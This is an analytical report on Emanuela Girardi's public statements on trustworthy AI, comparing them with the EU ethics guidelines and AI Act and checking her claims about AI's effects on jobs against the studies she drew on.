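# Emanuela Girardi's public writing and talks on AI ethics and trustworthy AI

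## Who is Emanuela Girardi, and what are the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI?

Emanuela Girardi is an Italian entrepreneur who explains artificial intelligence to the public and speaks on AI policy. She founded Pop AI (short for Popular Artificial Intelligence), a non-profit association, and she is president of Adra, the European association for AI, data and robotics, which works with the European Commission on research funding. Many of her topics fall under what European policymakers call trustworthy AI. The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group advising the Commission published in April 2019, define this as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. EU lawmakers still refer to these guidelines, so they are a reasonable standard to compare her statements with.

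Girardi came to AI from business. According to the profile *Emanuela Girardi* by AIxIA, the Italian association for AI, she studied business administration at Bocconi University in Milan and took a management master's in Louvain. She then worked in mobile telecoms, fibre broadband and video streaming, and later ran an Italian company in the car trade, where she worked on its digital transformation. She is not a computer scientist or an academic ethicist. In her talks she reports other people's findings rather than her own research, so the talks' reliability depends on whether she chose sound findings and reported them correctly.

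### Pop AI and the ministry's expert group

Girardi set up Pop AI in 2018, according to SIDO's profile *Emanuela Girardi*, a speaker page for a technology trade show in Lyon. AIxIA describes the association's purpose as explaining to people what AI technologies are and how they affect daily life. EOSC Future's profile *Emanuela Girardi*, written for a symposium on shared research data, adds that Pop AI also addresses companies and covers potential risks. Speakers usually supply such texts themselves, so these are good evidence of how Girardi describes Pop AI but weak evidence of what it has achieved. None of them gives the number of courses held or people reached.

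Her policy role began at about the same time. In late 2018 Italy's Ministry of Economic Development set up a group of 30 experts on AI, according to a later consultation text by the Governo italiano (the Italian government). The group met six times between January and May 2019, with subgroups on ethics and regulation, research, the data economy, skills, and public administration. The result was *Proposte per una strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale* (Gruppo di Esperti MISE sull'intelligenza artificiale, 2019). *Proposte* calls for Italy to put people and sustainable development ahead of the usual concern with industrial competitiveness, and coins the word "RenAIssance" for this approach. It also dismisses scenarios in which machines take over from humans as alarmist.

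AIxIA credits Girardi with having "co-written the Italian AI strategy", which is slightly inaccurate. The group wrote proposals, and stated that these were the work of independent experts and did not bind the government. The government then used them as the conceptual frame for its strategy. Other people wrote the later strategies. The Governo italiano's *Programma strategico Intelligenza Artificiale 2022-2024* (2021) thanks a working group of nine that did not include Girardi, and the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri (2026) attributes the strategy for 2024–2026 to a committee that the prime minister's office created in October 2023. In slides for the Labour Committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Italy's parliament, Girardi (2023) counted three Italian AI strategies and no plan for carrying them out.

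The 2019 proposals are also the work of thirty people, so they are poor evidence of what Girardi herself thinks.

### Which posts she holds now

The presidency of Adra is the best documented of Girardi's roles. *Puntini sull'AI* (2026), a programme on the Italian political radio station Radio Radicale, introduced her as president on 27 September 2026, four months after the general assembly of 20 May for which Adra's *Board of Directors Nomination* had announced board elections. She already held the post in 2023. Before that, she sat on Adra's board under Marina Bill, a vice president of the robot maker ABB. PAL Robotics, whose chief executive sat on the same board, listed Girardi among the directors for industry, as head of the company AI Value. She therefore entered Adra's leadership as a business representative, not as the founder of an educational charity.

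The dated evidence for her roles at Pop AI and AI Value is older. In May 2025, IOT Solutions World Congress' profile *Emanuela Girardi* listed her as president of Pop AI and as founder and chief executive of AI Value. None of her biographies makes clear what AI Value sells.

She has several board posts besides. AIM Congress' profile *Emanuela Girardi*, which is undated, has the longest list:

- the industrial board of AIxIA
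- the advisory board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories formerly named CLAIRE
- the board of the Fondazione per la Scuola, a schools foundation in Turin
- the vice presidency of IGF Italy, the national branch of a UN forum on internet governance
- the board of EquALL, a gender equality initiative that she co-founded

In May 2025, IOT Solutions World Congress also listed her as a board member of AIxIA, CAIRNE (under its old name), the Fondazione per la Scuola and IGF Italy. EquALL appears only in the undated list. Her teaching on AI and sustainable development at the Politecnico di Torino, in a master's programme named HumanAIze, is also mentioned only in undated profiles. All of these posts are current or recent, but the sources don't establish which. She is no longer a member of the ministry's group, although Adra's profile *Emanuela Girardi* still describes her membership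 in the present tense.

### Adra and its partnership with the Commission

Five European bodies from AI research, big data and robotics founded Adra on 21 May 2021. Adra now has more than 180 member organisations and recruits from large companies, start-ups, universities, public bodies and NGOs. b2match's *AI Data Robotics Association* dates Adra's memorandum with the Commission to 23 June 2021. By signing it, Adra became the private side of a public-private partnership.

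According to Girardi's slides for the deputies, the Commission contributes up to 1.3 billion euros from 2021 to 2030 through Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and private investors contribute up to the same amount through Adra. She labelled the partnership "co-programmed", an EU research policy term meaning that the two sides agree on priorities and each spends its own money. The public share therefore goes to projects that win competitive calls and does not pass through Adra's accounts. Adra influences the calls by publishing a research agenda with recommendations for the programmes on which they are based.

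Girardi listed the partnership's general objectives as European sovereignty over these technologies, European leadership in them and a stronger competitive position. Ethics is not among them, though Adra describes its research agenda as a vision for trustworthy AI, data and robotics.

Girardi therefore speaks in two roles that sometimes call for different things. As a public educator she has to tell people when a tool is unreliable, but as president of Adra she represents organisations that gain when Europe funds and buys European AI. The difference hardly matters when she asks for more training in AI skills. It matters more when she tells legislators that Europe should develop its own generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code on request), because Adra's members are among those who would develop it. Her advice may still be right, but it needs support from people without a stake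 in it. The slides for the deputies, her fullest written statement of her views, identify her only as president of Adra and do not mention Pop AI.

### Her public work

These are the appearances for which a date or a subject is on record:

- 31 March 2020, for a policy audience. The Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to the American think tank ITIF, held a webinar on how the European AI community could respond to COVID-19. ITIF's profile *Emanuela Girardi* lists it as her event.
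- 2023, for researchers. EOSC Future announced a talk on the potential impact of AI on research.
- 15 November 2023, for members of parliament. This is the date on the slides for the Labour Committee. They cover Adra, AI as a general-purpose technology (one that can change a whole economy, as steam power and electricity did), the effects of AI on work, training, the role of government and safety in the workplace.
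- Probably 2024, for the technology trade. SIDO listed her as a speaker in Lyon, with no topic.
- 13 May 2025, for industry. At the IOT Solutions World Congress she had a half-hour solo session, "Physical AI and Europe's Future in the Global AI Race". Physical AI is AI built into robots and other machines.
- 27 September 2026, for Italian radio listeners. The interview on Radio Radicale dealt with physical AI in factories, farming and logistics, with industrial data, and with Europe's technological sovereignty.
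- Undated. Womentech's profile *Emanuela Girardi* announced her for a session on "skills and models for a sustainable society".

The list is certainly incomplete, because someone with this many positions speaks far more often than seven times in six years. It also includes no signed article. Only the parliamentary slides give her own wording at any length, and, as notes for a speech, they leave out most of the reasoning. For the radio interview, there is a recording and a short summary by the broadcaster, which may not use her words. For the other events, there is only a title or a sentence from the organiser.

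None of the titles mentions ethics, bias or trust. The two most recent appearances are about robots and European industrial strength, which are Adra's focus. There is almost no record of the everyday teaching that Pop AI exists to do.

### Who wrote the EU guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence wrote the guidelines. The European Commission had planned for up to 30 members in its call for applications. It appointed 52, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation with a seat in the group, reported 500 applications. The membership changed over time, and Breton (2022), answering a European Parliament question for the Commission, gave the final count as 50: 23 from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from civil society and public bodies.

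Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, criticized industry's share in it. He complained in *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that the group had given up the "red lines" he had helped to draft, including those on lethal autonomous weapons and social scoring, and he called the result ethics washing.

Girardi was not a member of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote the guidelines. The guidelines list the group's 52 members, including Italians such as the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the IBM researcher Francesca Rossi, but not Girardi. Her profiles are easy to misread because ITIF places her in the "High-Level Expert Group on AI of the Italian Government" and EOSC Future uses almost the same title. Both mean the Italian ministry's thirty experts, who called themselves simply a group of experts. She has very probably known the EU guidelines since they came out, because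 the Italian experts published their proposals three months later, with one section on the European strategy and another titled "From ethics to trustworthiness".

### What the guidelines ask for

To be trustworthy, an AI system must comply with the law, respect ethical principles and values, and be robust, both technically and in its social setting. Robustness matters because even a well-meant system can do harm by accident. The experts left the legal component aside and wrote their guidance on the other two.

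The experts started from four principles derived from fundamental rights in EU law. Respect for human autonomy means that AI should not coerce, deceive or manipulate people. Prevention of harm covers physical and mental harm, with special attention to vulnerable groups. Fairness means a just distribution of benefits and burdens, freedom from unfair bias, and a way for people to contest decisions. Explicability requires developers to be open about what a system is for and, as far as possible, able to explain its decisions to those affected. The experts admitted that these principles can conflict. For example, predictive policing might prevent harm by reducing crime, but its surveillance intrudes on liberty and privacy. They called for reasoned and accountable deliberation in such cases and offered no formula for resolving them.

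From the principles they drew seven requirements for people who build and use AI:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed choices about the system and can step in or overrule it.
2. Technical robustness and safety: it withstands attacks, gives accurate and repeatable results, and has a fallback when something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: it protects personal data, and someone controls the quality of the data and access to them.
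4. Transparency: experts can trace how it reached a result, and users know that they are dealing with a machine.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: it avoids unfair bias and works for people of all ages and abilities.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: its makers consider the effects on society, democracy and the planet.
7. Accountability: auditors can examine it, and people it harms can obtain redress.

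The guidelines ended with a draft list of questions for organisations to ask themselves about each requirement. Companies and other bodies tried it out, and in July 2020 the group published a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, together with an online tool. None of the seven requirements is specifically about work, Girardi's main subject, but the revised list has a separate set of questions under the sixth about a system's impact on work and skills.

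The guidelines are voluntary. The Commission had stated in its call for members that the group's output would not commit it to any particular follow-up, and no authority can fine a company for ignoring the guidelines. The AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI, has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The guidelines appear in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles and create no duties by themselves. Recital 27 lists the seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles", which developers should build into their models where possible and which should serve as a basis for codes of conduct. Several of the seven also have binding counterparts in the articles. For example, providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk have to make human oversight possible and meet rules on data quality, transparency and robustness. But the Act leaves environmental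 sustainability mostly to voluntary codes.

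## How do her views on trustworthy AI and bias compare with the EU guidelines?

Girardi defines trustworthy AI in the same terms as the EU guidelines, but her main proposal is that Europe should build its own generative AI and train it on European values. The guidelines instead set out properties a system should have and procedures its makers should follow. These apply wherever the makers are based, so building a model in Europe is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet them.

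### Her case for European models

Girardi made the case to the Labour Committee in November 2023, on a single slide about which AI companies should adopt. It runs roughly like this:

1. Italian and European companies mostly use American generative models, and there are no valid European alternatives yet.
2. Generative AI has limits and risks, such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and bias.
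3. It is therefore important to develop generative models in Europe and train them on European values.
4. This takes money, data, computing power, skilled people and large public-private partnerships, such as the one around the German company Aleph Alpha.

Girardi mentioned hallucinations and bias only in brackets, with one word for each. She gave no example of a biased system and no measurement of American or European models, though she may have said more aloud. Her first point was broadly right for 2023, though that depends on what counts as a valid alternative, since the French company Mistral had released its first model that September.

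The slide combines two arguments. The first is that Europe shouldn't rely on foreign suppliers for an important technology, which is why she put the slide under the heading of European strategic autonomy. The second is about quality and rests on the assumption that models trained in Europe would have fewer of the faults she named. Only the first argument would hold if European models were just as biased as American ones.

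### Would European training reduce bias?

Hallucinations are the easier case, because a language model generates text by predicting what is likely to come next and can produce a plausible falsehood wherever its developers are. More Italian text in the training data might well reduce errors about Italian law or geography, but that improvement would come from better data and have little to do with values.

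Bias is harder because people use the word for two different problems. One is cultural slant, as when a model treats American assumptions about religion or health insurance as normal. European training could plausibly reduce this. Alexandra Geese, a German Green member of the European Parliament, makes a similar case in the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *3 Questions on the "AI Continent Action Plan" to Alexandra Geese MEP*. She argues that values and ideologies are deeply embedded in language models, so if the values of the Americans who control them change, European societies will be affected too.

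The EU guidelines are concerned with the other problem, the unfair treatment of particular people or groups. European origin gives little reason to expect fairer treatment, because European data reflect European prejudices. In *AI Generativa, Bias e Fairness nei Sistemi Socio-Tecnici*, slides from the Politecnico di Torino, Ullasci (2026) says that generative models reproduce social hierarchies and make them look objective. If an Italian company trains a system on its own past promotions, and most of those went to men, the system can learn to prefer men without any American data.

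The philosopher Daniela Tafani (2023), in *Etica dell'intelligenza artificiale e cattura culturale*, goes further. She argues that decisions based on machine learning discriminate by their nature, because the systems sort people into classes using any regularity in the data. One of her examples is a borrower who pays a higher interest rate for buying the same brand of beer as people who defaulted. If she is right, changing the source of the data would change who suffers discrimination but wouldn't remove it. That seems too strong as a claim about every system, since developers can measure and reduce some unfair gaps, but her argument does show why the place of training can't settle whether a system discriminates.

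To test Girardi's claim that European training would help with bias, researchers could give European and American models of similar size and age the same Italian job applications, changing only the applicant's name, and compare the scores. But a difference might come from the developers' methods rather than the models' origin. A cleaner test would be to train one model further on European material and measure its bias before and after. Girardi cited neither kind of test, so her claim is a hypothesis, plausible for cultural slant but doubtful for discrimination.

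The EU guidelines recommend that developers remove discriminatory bias during data collection where possible, check the system's purpose and decisions, and hire people from varied backgrounds. An Italian hospital could ask any supplier, European or American, for evidence of these steps. The experts also hoped that trustworthy AI would give European industry a competitive advantage.

### What "European values" means

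Girardi didn't define European values for the deputies. Adra also referred to European values that month, when it signed an agreement with EIT Digital, an EU-backed network for digital innovation. The partners wanted "a truly European AI Model" built on competitive products and European values. In the announcement, Girardi spoke more generally about the benefits for members and the need for a common position on social and technological challenges.

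A January 2025 statement by Adra, EIT Digital and the European AI Forum is more specific. They called on the Commission to invest in a model reflecting European values, which they listed as "transparency, accountability and sustainability", according to Agence Europe's *European Union must impose a 'third way' in field of artificial intelligence*. The statement comes from organisations, so it doesn't prove what Girardi meant in 2023. All three values correspond to requirements in the EU guidelines, and none depends on where a company trains its model. The list omits fairness, the value that bears most directly on bias.

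The same statement called for an "EU AI Stack", which *European AI Associations Call for European AI Sovereignty* (Pingen, 2025) describes as energy-efficient and strategically autonomous AI infrastructure. In slides from that June, Adra (2025) also argued both that dependence on non-EU technology creates risks and that Europe needs AI aligned with its values. Radio Radicale's summary of Girardi's September 2026 interview, written in the programme's words, describes technological sovereignty as the ability to keep operating, to negotiate and to choose. It mentions European alternatives but not values or bias.

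Reducing dependence is a better argument for European models than fairness, because a company that can switch suppliers has some protection against price rises, export bans and sudden changes in a model's behaviour, whether or not the European model is fairer. Geese, who is outside Adra, reaches a similar conclusion.

### Her talk to researchers in Madrid

Girardi came closest to the guidelines in a talk on 20 September 2023. In her slides, *Regulating AI in the EU and impacts on the research sector* (Girardi, 2023), she listed the guidelines in a timeline of EU documents and defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, the guidelines' three components. One slide contains only the term "human-centric AI", which means AI that serves people's wellbeing and rights and that people can oversee. She did not list the guidelines' four principles or seven requirements.

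She presented trustworthy AI as Europe's position in a global race, alongside China's plan to lead the world by 2030 and innovation driven by big technology companies. (She dated the Chinese plan to 2016, but Beijing published it in July 2017.) She then explained that the AI Act, which was still a proposal, would impose different measures at four levels of risk.

She concluded that Europe needs to balance regulation and innovation. In support of regulation, she quoted the Commission's presentation of the Act: "On AI, trust is a must, not a nice to have." On innovation, she cited a December 2022 survey of start-ups by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in business. By her account, 33% of the start-ups' products could count as high-risk, and two thirds of respondents expected the Act to harm AI innovation in Europe. The survey was done before lawmakers had agreed on the text, so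 it can't show how the Act affected innovation. She also passed on the EU institutions' assurance that the rules would cover commercial uses but not scientific research.

She didn't specify where the balance should lie. The foreword to Adra's *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027* (Heintz, Belbachir and Curry, 2024) similarly calls for managing risks "both through regulation and innovation". The agenda also treats public trust partly as a condition for sales, because unfounded mistrust slows the uptake of AI and markets may suffer where people don't understand the real dangers. The EU guidelines limit such balancing by treating some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute.

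### The seven requirements, one by one

The table covers the slides for the Chamber and for Madrid. "Argued" means that Girardi gave a reason or a proposal, and "mentioned" means that she only named the subject. "Absent" means that the subject is in neither set of slides, but she may still think the requirement is important.

| Requirement | Status | What she wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Mentioned | "Human-centric AI" as a heading; a call to teach people to use AI safely and knowingly. Nothing on overruling a system |
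| Technical robustness and safety | Mentioned | "Robust AI" as a component of trustworthy AI; hallucinations as a current limit |
| Privacy and data governance | Absent | Data only as a resource for training models and preventing accidents; EU data laws only in a timeline |
| Transparency | Absent | A call to explain AI to the public, but nothing on tracing or explaining a system's decisions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Mentioned | Bias as a current risk; more women in AI and science |
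| Societal and environmental well-being | Argued | Effects on jobs, inequality and deaths at work; the environment only in Adra's objectives |
| Accountability | Absent | Nothing on audits or on redress for people whom a system harms |

Girardi says most about AI's effects on society as a whole and least about what one person can demand of a particular system, such as an explanation, a correction or compensation. Her audiences partly explain this, since a labour committee will ask about jobs, and researchers in 2023 wanted to know whether the AI Act would apply to them. But she was telling the deputies how companies should choose their AI, and the three absent requirements are among the most useful for that decision. A small company can't judge the values in a model's training data, but it can ask for documentation, terms on personal data and a contact person for when something goes wrong.

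### Who should regulate, and who should pay

Girardi told the deputies that regulation is important but is Europe's job: "Non si può regolamentare in Italia" (it can't be done in Italy). Italy had no AI institute, dedicated budget, AI ministry or AI team in government, and she wanted the Italian government to correct this neglect. She said this would take billions of euros. She also asked for experts from research, government, industry and civil society to take part.

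Eleven days later a group of Italian and foreign scientists published *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, an open letter on the AI Act. Its signatories include Fosca Giannotti, Dino Pedreschi, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They named the same two faults as Girardi, bias and hallucinations, and like her they noted that most of the models came from outside Europe. But unlike her, they concluded that the EU should impose binding rules on the companies that make the models. Otherwise, they argued, small European firms that build products on these models would bear the full burden of compliance without any control over the models. They also considered voluntary codes insufficient.

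The two proposals are compatible, but the scientists' proposal deals more directly with bias because it would apply to the American models that Italian companies were already using. It also shows that Girardi's division of labour leaves out Italy's part in making European rules. The signatories addressed their letter to the Italian government because governments negotiate EU laws. AIxIA, on whose board Girardi has sat, also signed the letter, but that doesn't establish her own view. The final AI Act did include binding duties for makers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

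Italy then passed its own AI law, Law 132 of 2025, which came into force on 10 October 2025. It made Italy the first EU member state with a comprehensive framework law on AI, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025). The law sets principles for the research, development and use of AI, and makes it a crime to harm people by spreading deepfakes of them without their consent. But it adds no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. Girardi's statement was therefore too broad, but nearly true of the rules developers have to follow.

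Italy has moved some way towards the funding and institute Girardi asked for. Law 132 allows up to one billion euros of public investment in companies working on AI, cybersecurity or quantum technology. That maximum is at the bottom of the range she had in mind, and AI gets only part of it. Italy also now has AI4I, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence for industry, based in Turin. It first presented its strategic plan for 2026–2030 to the public there on 20 February 2026, according to AI4I's *AI as infrastructure, not hype* (2026). At the event, Fabio Pammolli called AI "the new dynamo", much the same comparison with electricity that Girardi had made to the deputies. However, the plan is for one institute's own work, and she had asked for an institute that would put the national strategy into practice.

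Aleph Alpha turned out to be a poor example to follow. When Girardi recommended it, the company had just announced a funding round of about $500 million, with Bosch and the retail group Schwarz among the investors. In September 2024 its founder, Jonas Andrulis, announced a move away from building language models and towards software that helps companies and public bodies use AI, because he said a European language model was no longer enough to support a business. This suggests that the list of ingredients on Girardi's slide leaves out an important one, customers who will pay for the result, though one company's change of course doesn't prove that Europe can't build competitive models.

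TechVisory's president, Franco Bernabè, writes in the foreword to its *Dal modello alla fabbrica* (2026) that even the largest European economy lacks the financial and industrial means to rebuild the whole AI value chain within its borders. This supports Girardi's call for European collaboration and counts against a purely national approach.

### Does talk of trust serve industry?

Some critics object to the whole approach because they think talk of ethics and trust mainly protects the companies that sell AI. They criticize the EU expert group and the big technology companies rather than Girardi, but she uses the terms they object to.

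Thomas Metzinger, who accused the expert group of ethics washing, also rejected the phrase "trustworthy AI". In his 2019 article he argued that only people can be trustworthy and that the phrase was a marketing story for future customers. He argued that robust AI would only make an unethical company more effective at behaving unethically. He still considered the guidelines the best text on the subject anywhere. His point about people supports Girardi's concern about dependence on foreign suppliers, because if trust belongs to people and institutions, it matters who controls a model and which courts can reach them. But it weakens her other argument, since a "European" label would then be little evidence about the model itself.

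Tafani argues that the companies responded to evidence of discrimination with "AI ethics" because ethics, unlike law, carries no penalties, and that they fund research in the field to keep its results compatible with their business. She compares them to a technician who, called to repair a washing machine that floods the house, insists that it works perfectly and only needs to be programmed for fairness. She also counts the "innovation principle" among the industry's narratives, which is a reason to ask what anyone who calls for a balance with innovation would give up. In 2023 she listed text generators among products that do not work, which is plainly wrong now, but her argument about who benefits from voluntary ethics doesn't depend on that claim.

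The best reply is that binding law followed in the EU. The AI Act bans social scoring, one of the red lines Metzinger wanted, and its recitals cite the guidelines. Girardi did not offer ethics as a substitute for law, and she devoted much of the Madrid talk to the Act. However, the citation shows only that lawmakers used the guidelines, not that the bans and duties would have been missing without them. The Act also exempts military systems, so it doesn't cover autonomous weapons, another of Metzinger's red lines. Tafani's objection to human oversight applies to the law as much as to the guidelines. She argues that a person who supposedly supervises an automated system often can't control it, makes its use look legitimate and takes the blame when it fails.

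## What does she say AI will do to work, and do her figures hold up?

Girardi told the Labour Committee that AI would change a large share of work within a few years, including skilled office work, and that it could also prevent workplace deaths. Her best-documented figures come from real studies, but most measure exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could affect. She sometimes presented these figures as forecasts of what AI will do. Three years later, the clearest sign of trouble is in the United States, where employers are hiring fewer office workers.

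### When the committee heard her

The hearing took place on 15 November 2023, the date on her slides. The committee's final report, Camera dei deputati's *Indagine conoscitiva sul rapporto tra intelligenza artificiale e mondo del lavoro* (2025), lists representatives of Adra among that day's witnesses. The file name of her slides includes a February 2024 date, which is probably when the Chamber uploaded them. The file name of the labour minister's text for 26 October 2023, *Audizione del Ministro in XI Commissione*, also includes a February 2024 date.

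By April 2024, the committee had heard 80 witnesses on how generative AI might change the Italian labour market. Dagnino (2024) reviewed their evidence in *Intelligenza Artificiale e mercati del lavoro*, written for CNEL, a public body that advises on the economy and labour. Most witnesses did not expect mass unemployment. Dagnino cites Adra on two other points, the need for a common European effort and the need for more AI in public administration.

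### AI as a general-purpose technology

Girardi began by claiming that AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam power, electricity and information technology. Economists use the term for technologies that spread widely, keep improving and lead people to invent other things that depend on them.

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues applied this test to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. (The second "GPTs" stands for general-purpose technologies.) They focused on the first condition and estimated that about 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to these models. The computer scientist Giuseppe Attardi also called AI a general-purpose technology when he spoke to the committee (*Indagine Conoscitiva su Rapporto IA Lavoro*, 2024), so Girardi's claim was a mainstream one.

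It fits less well with the speed she predicted. Girardi expected generative AI to reach over 40% of occupations within three years and everyone to have a personal chatbot within five. Eloundou and colleagues point out that the effects of such technologies unfold over decades, because companies first have to find new ways of working. Chatbots can spread faster than electric motors did, since anyone with a phone can use one, but a bank that gives its staff a chatbot still has to decide who checks the answers, which steps to drop and what to do with the time saved.

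### Where her job figures come from

One slide has four sets of figures about jobs:

- Generative AI could affect over 40% of occupations within three years.
- It could raise world GDP by 7%, about 7 trillion dollars, and expose the equivalent of more than 300 million full-time jobs to automation.
- AI built into existing digital systems and machinery will be able to carry out between 47% and 56% of work tasks, with effects on half of the 158 million people employed in the US.
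- 9% of jobs are at risk of disappearing completely, and 35% will change profoundly.

She named no source for any of these figures. The second set matches a widely quoted Goldman Sachs forecast from March 2023, but the origin of the first and last is unclear. This matters most for the 9%, the only figure about jobs disappearing, because without a source readers can't tell which countries or years it covers.

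The third set comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper by four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI. It uses a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 classed a task as exposed if they judged that AI could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality of the work.

The human raters thought that a chatbot alone could halve the time for about 15 out of 100 typical tasks, and that the time for another 32 or so could be halved if someone first built extra software around the model. The total of 47 is the lower end of Girardi's range. GPT-4's ratings gave 56, the upper end.

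Her version differs from the study in three ways. First, the study measures whether AI could halve the time a task takes, while she describes AI doing the task. An accountant who uses AI to finish a report in two hours instead of four has still written the report. But Eloundou and colleagues noticed in their own checks that AI could do the core of the work, or nearly all of it, in most tasks that met this threshold, so her wording is exaggerated but has some basis.

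Second, she used the highest estimate. The researchers preferred a measure that counts tasks that need extra software at half weight, which gives 31% to 35%. Her "half of US workers" also looks like their upper estimate, in which 49% of workers could have at least half of their tasks exposed. Their main estimate was 19%.

Third, she wrote that AI "will be able to" do these tasks, but the researchers did not predict timing. They also warned that their raters knew language models well but not most of the occupations they judged.

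Less alarming evidence was available at the time. In September 2023 Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's director for employment, reported in a presentation in Italian, *Intelligenza Artificiale e Lavoro*, that there was no evidence so far of significant negative effects on total employment. The committee's final report cites two other studies from that year, by the OECD and the International Labour Organization, which both found that generative AI was more likely to augment jobs than to destroy them.

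### The consultants and the freelancers

Girardi had better sources for her slide on office work, where she cited two studies by name. She seems to have taken her account of them from a *Financial Times* column by John Burn-Murdoch, which she did not credit. Today in the Markets reposted the column as *What we know about generative AI and the white-collar worker*. Several of her sentences are close translations of his, including the conclusion that being more skilled does not protect workers from losing work or earnings. Readers were discussing the column by 10 November 2023, five days before the hearing, under Slashdot's *Generative AI Already Taking White Collar Jobs and Wages in Online Freelancing* (2023).

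The first study, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, was an experiment with 758 staff of Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. The researchers first measured how well everyone did a task without AI. They then randomly assigned people to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

About half of the consultants did small tasks that suited GPT-4, 18 in all, on developing a new product. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and were 25.1% faster. Girardi's rounded versions of both figures are correct. She also wrote that their work was 40% better, the figure in circulation in 2023. In the published version of the paper, the average quality score was 4.38 without AI and 5.68 or 5.86 with it, an improvement of 30% to 34%.

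The other half had to solve a business problem by combining figures with interviews, which the researchers had picked because GPT-4 handled it badly. Of the consultants working without AI, 84% got it right, compared with 71% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had an introduction to prompting. The answers written with AI were more convincing despite being wrong more often, because they scored higher for coherence.

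Girardi left this half out, although Burn-Murdoch's column mentions it. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4 and might well solve that problem, but a better model doesn't remove the consultants' difficulty in telling which tasks it would get wrong. The omitted result was arguably more useful for legislators interested in trustworthy AI, because it suggests that having a person check the output, as the EU guidelines recommend, can fail even when that person is an expert.

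The second study examined pay and work in a real market. For *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023) collected the work histories of 92,547 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for short projects. They compared writers, proofreaders and copy-editors with freelancers in less affected fields, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any gap that opened between them afterwards was due to ChatGPT.

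The writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% relative to the others and their earnings by 5.2%. Designers had similar losses after image generators came out in 2022. Girardi called the drop in jobs "significant", which is statistically correct, but she gave no numbers, and a deputy might have imagined a much larger one. The average freelancer in the data earned 171 dollars a month on the site, so a 5.2% loss is about 9 dollars a month.

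### Are higher qualifications no shield?

The freelancer study supports a narrower claim than Girardi's. Hui and colleagues measured freelancers' quality by past earnings, completed jobs, client ratings and hourly rates, and found that good freelancers lost as much as the rest or more. They did not compare people with and without degrees. They also cautioned that highly skilled workers on Upwork may not be highly skilled compared with the wider workforce.

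The consultant experiment doesn't test her conclusion, because nobody in it could lose a job or a client. Girardi noted that the less qualified gained most, but all the participants worked at a firm that accepts about 1% of applicants, so "less qualified" only means weaker within that group. At most, the result suggests that AI could shrink the advantage of the best performers.

Her third piece of evidence was OpenAI's estimate that people on six-figure salaries are about three times as exposed to AI as people earning 30,000 dollars. This estimate also measures exposure, which may not hurt workers. A lawyer who uses AI to draft contracts twice as fast may earn more.

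Later evidence is mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that new US graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI have started out with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, so a degree gave them little protection. But *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), by Edlich and Slok of the investment firm Apollo, found the opposite pattern among workers in general, based on records of what people actually do with AI. Real wage growth in highly exposed occupations dropped by 6.7% after 2023, with losses concentrated among the lowest paid and no significant loss for top earners.

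Freelancers have also fared unevenly since 2023. Creatives Unite's *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* reports that translation, basic copywriting and simple graphic design have suffered most, while Upwork has seen growth in contracts worth more than 1,000 dollars. The growth claim comes from Upwork itself, which has an interest in reporting good results, but it fits the wage data. Together they suggest that experience and high-value work have given some protection and that a qualification alone gives less, especially to beginners, so Girardi's "no shield" was too strong.

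### Her three-year forecast, in November 2026

Girardi forecast that AI could affect over 40% of occupations within three years, a period that ended in November 2026. The forecast is hard to prove wrong because she didn't define "affect". If it includes any use of AI at work, she was probably right. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a PwC survey from August in which 53% of US employees used AI at least a few times a year.

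If it means a serious change to most people's work, the evidence is weaker. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's researchers had found actual use of AI still far below what was technically possible. They also found that 30% of workers, such as cooks and mechanics, had no exposure to it. In a McKinsey survey that Rike and Buchanan also cite, 14% of respondents said AI had reduced their organisation's workforce, and two thirds reported little or no change. A year earlier, 32% had expected a reduction.

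The most worrying figures come from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US. According to their report, summarized in Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth suggested it would. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, roughly 2%, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers had hired fewer people rather than laying workers off. Entry-level jobs also made up a smaller share of job advertisements than usual in industries that use AI widely.

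The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Burn-Murdoch has also become more cautious, writing in a later column, *What the AI 'jobpocalypse' narrative misses*, that the most exposed occupations are as likely to have grown as to have shrunk.

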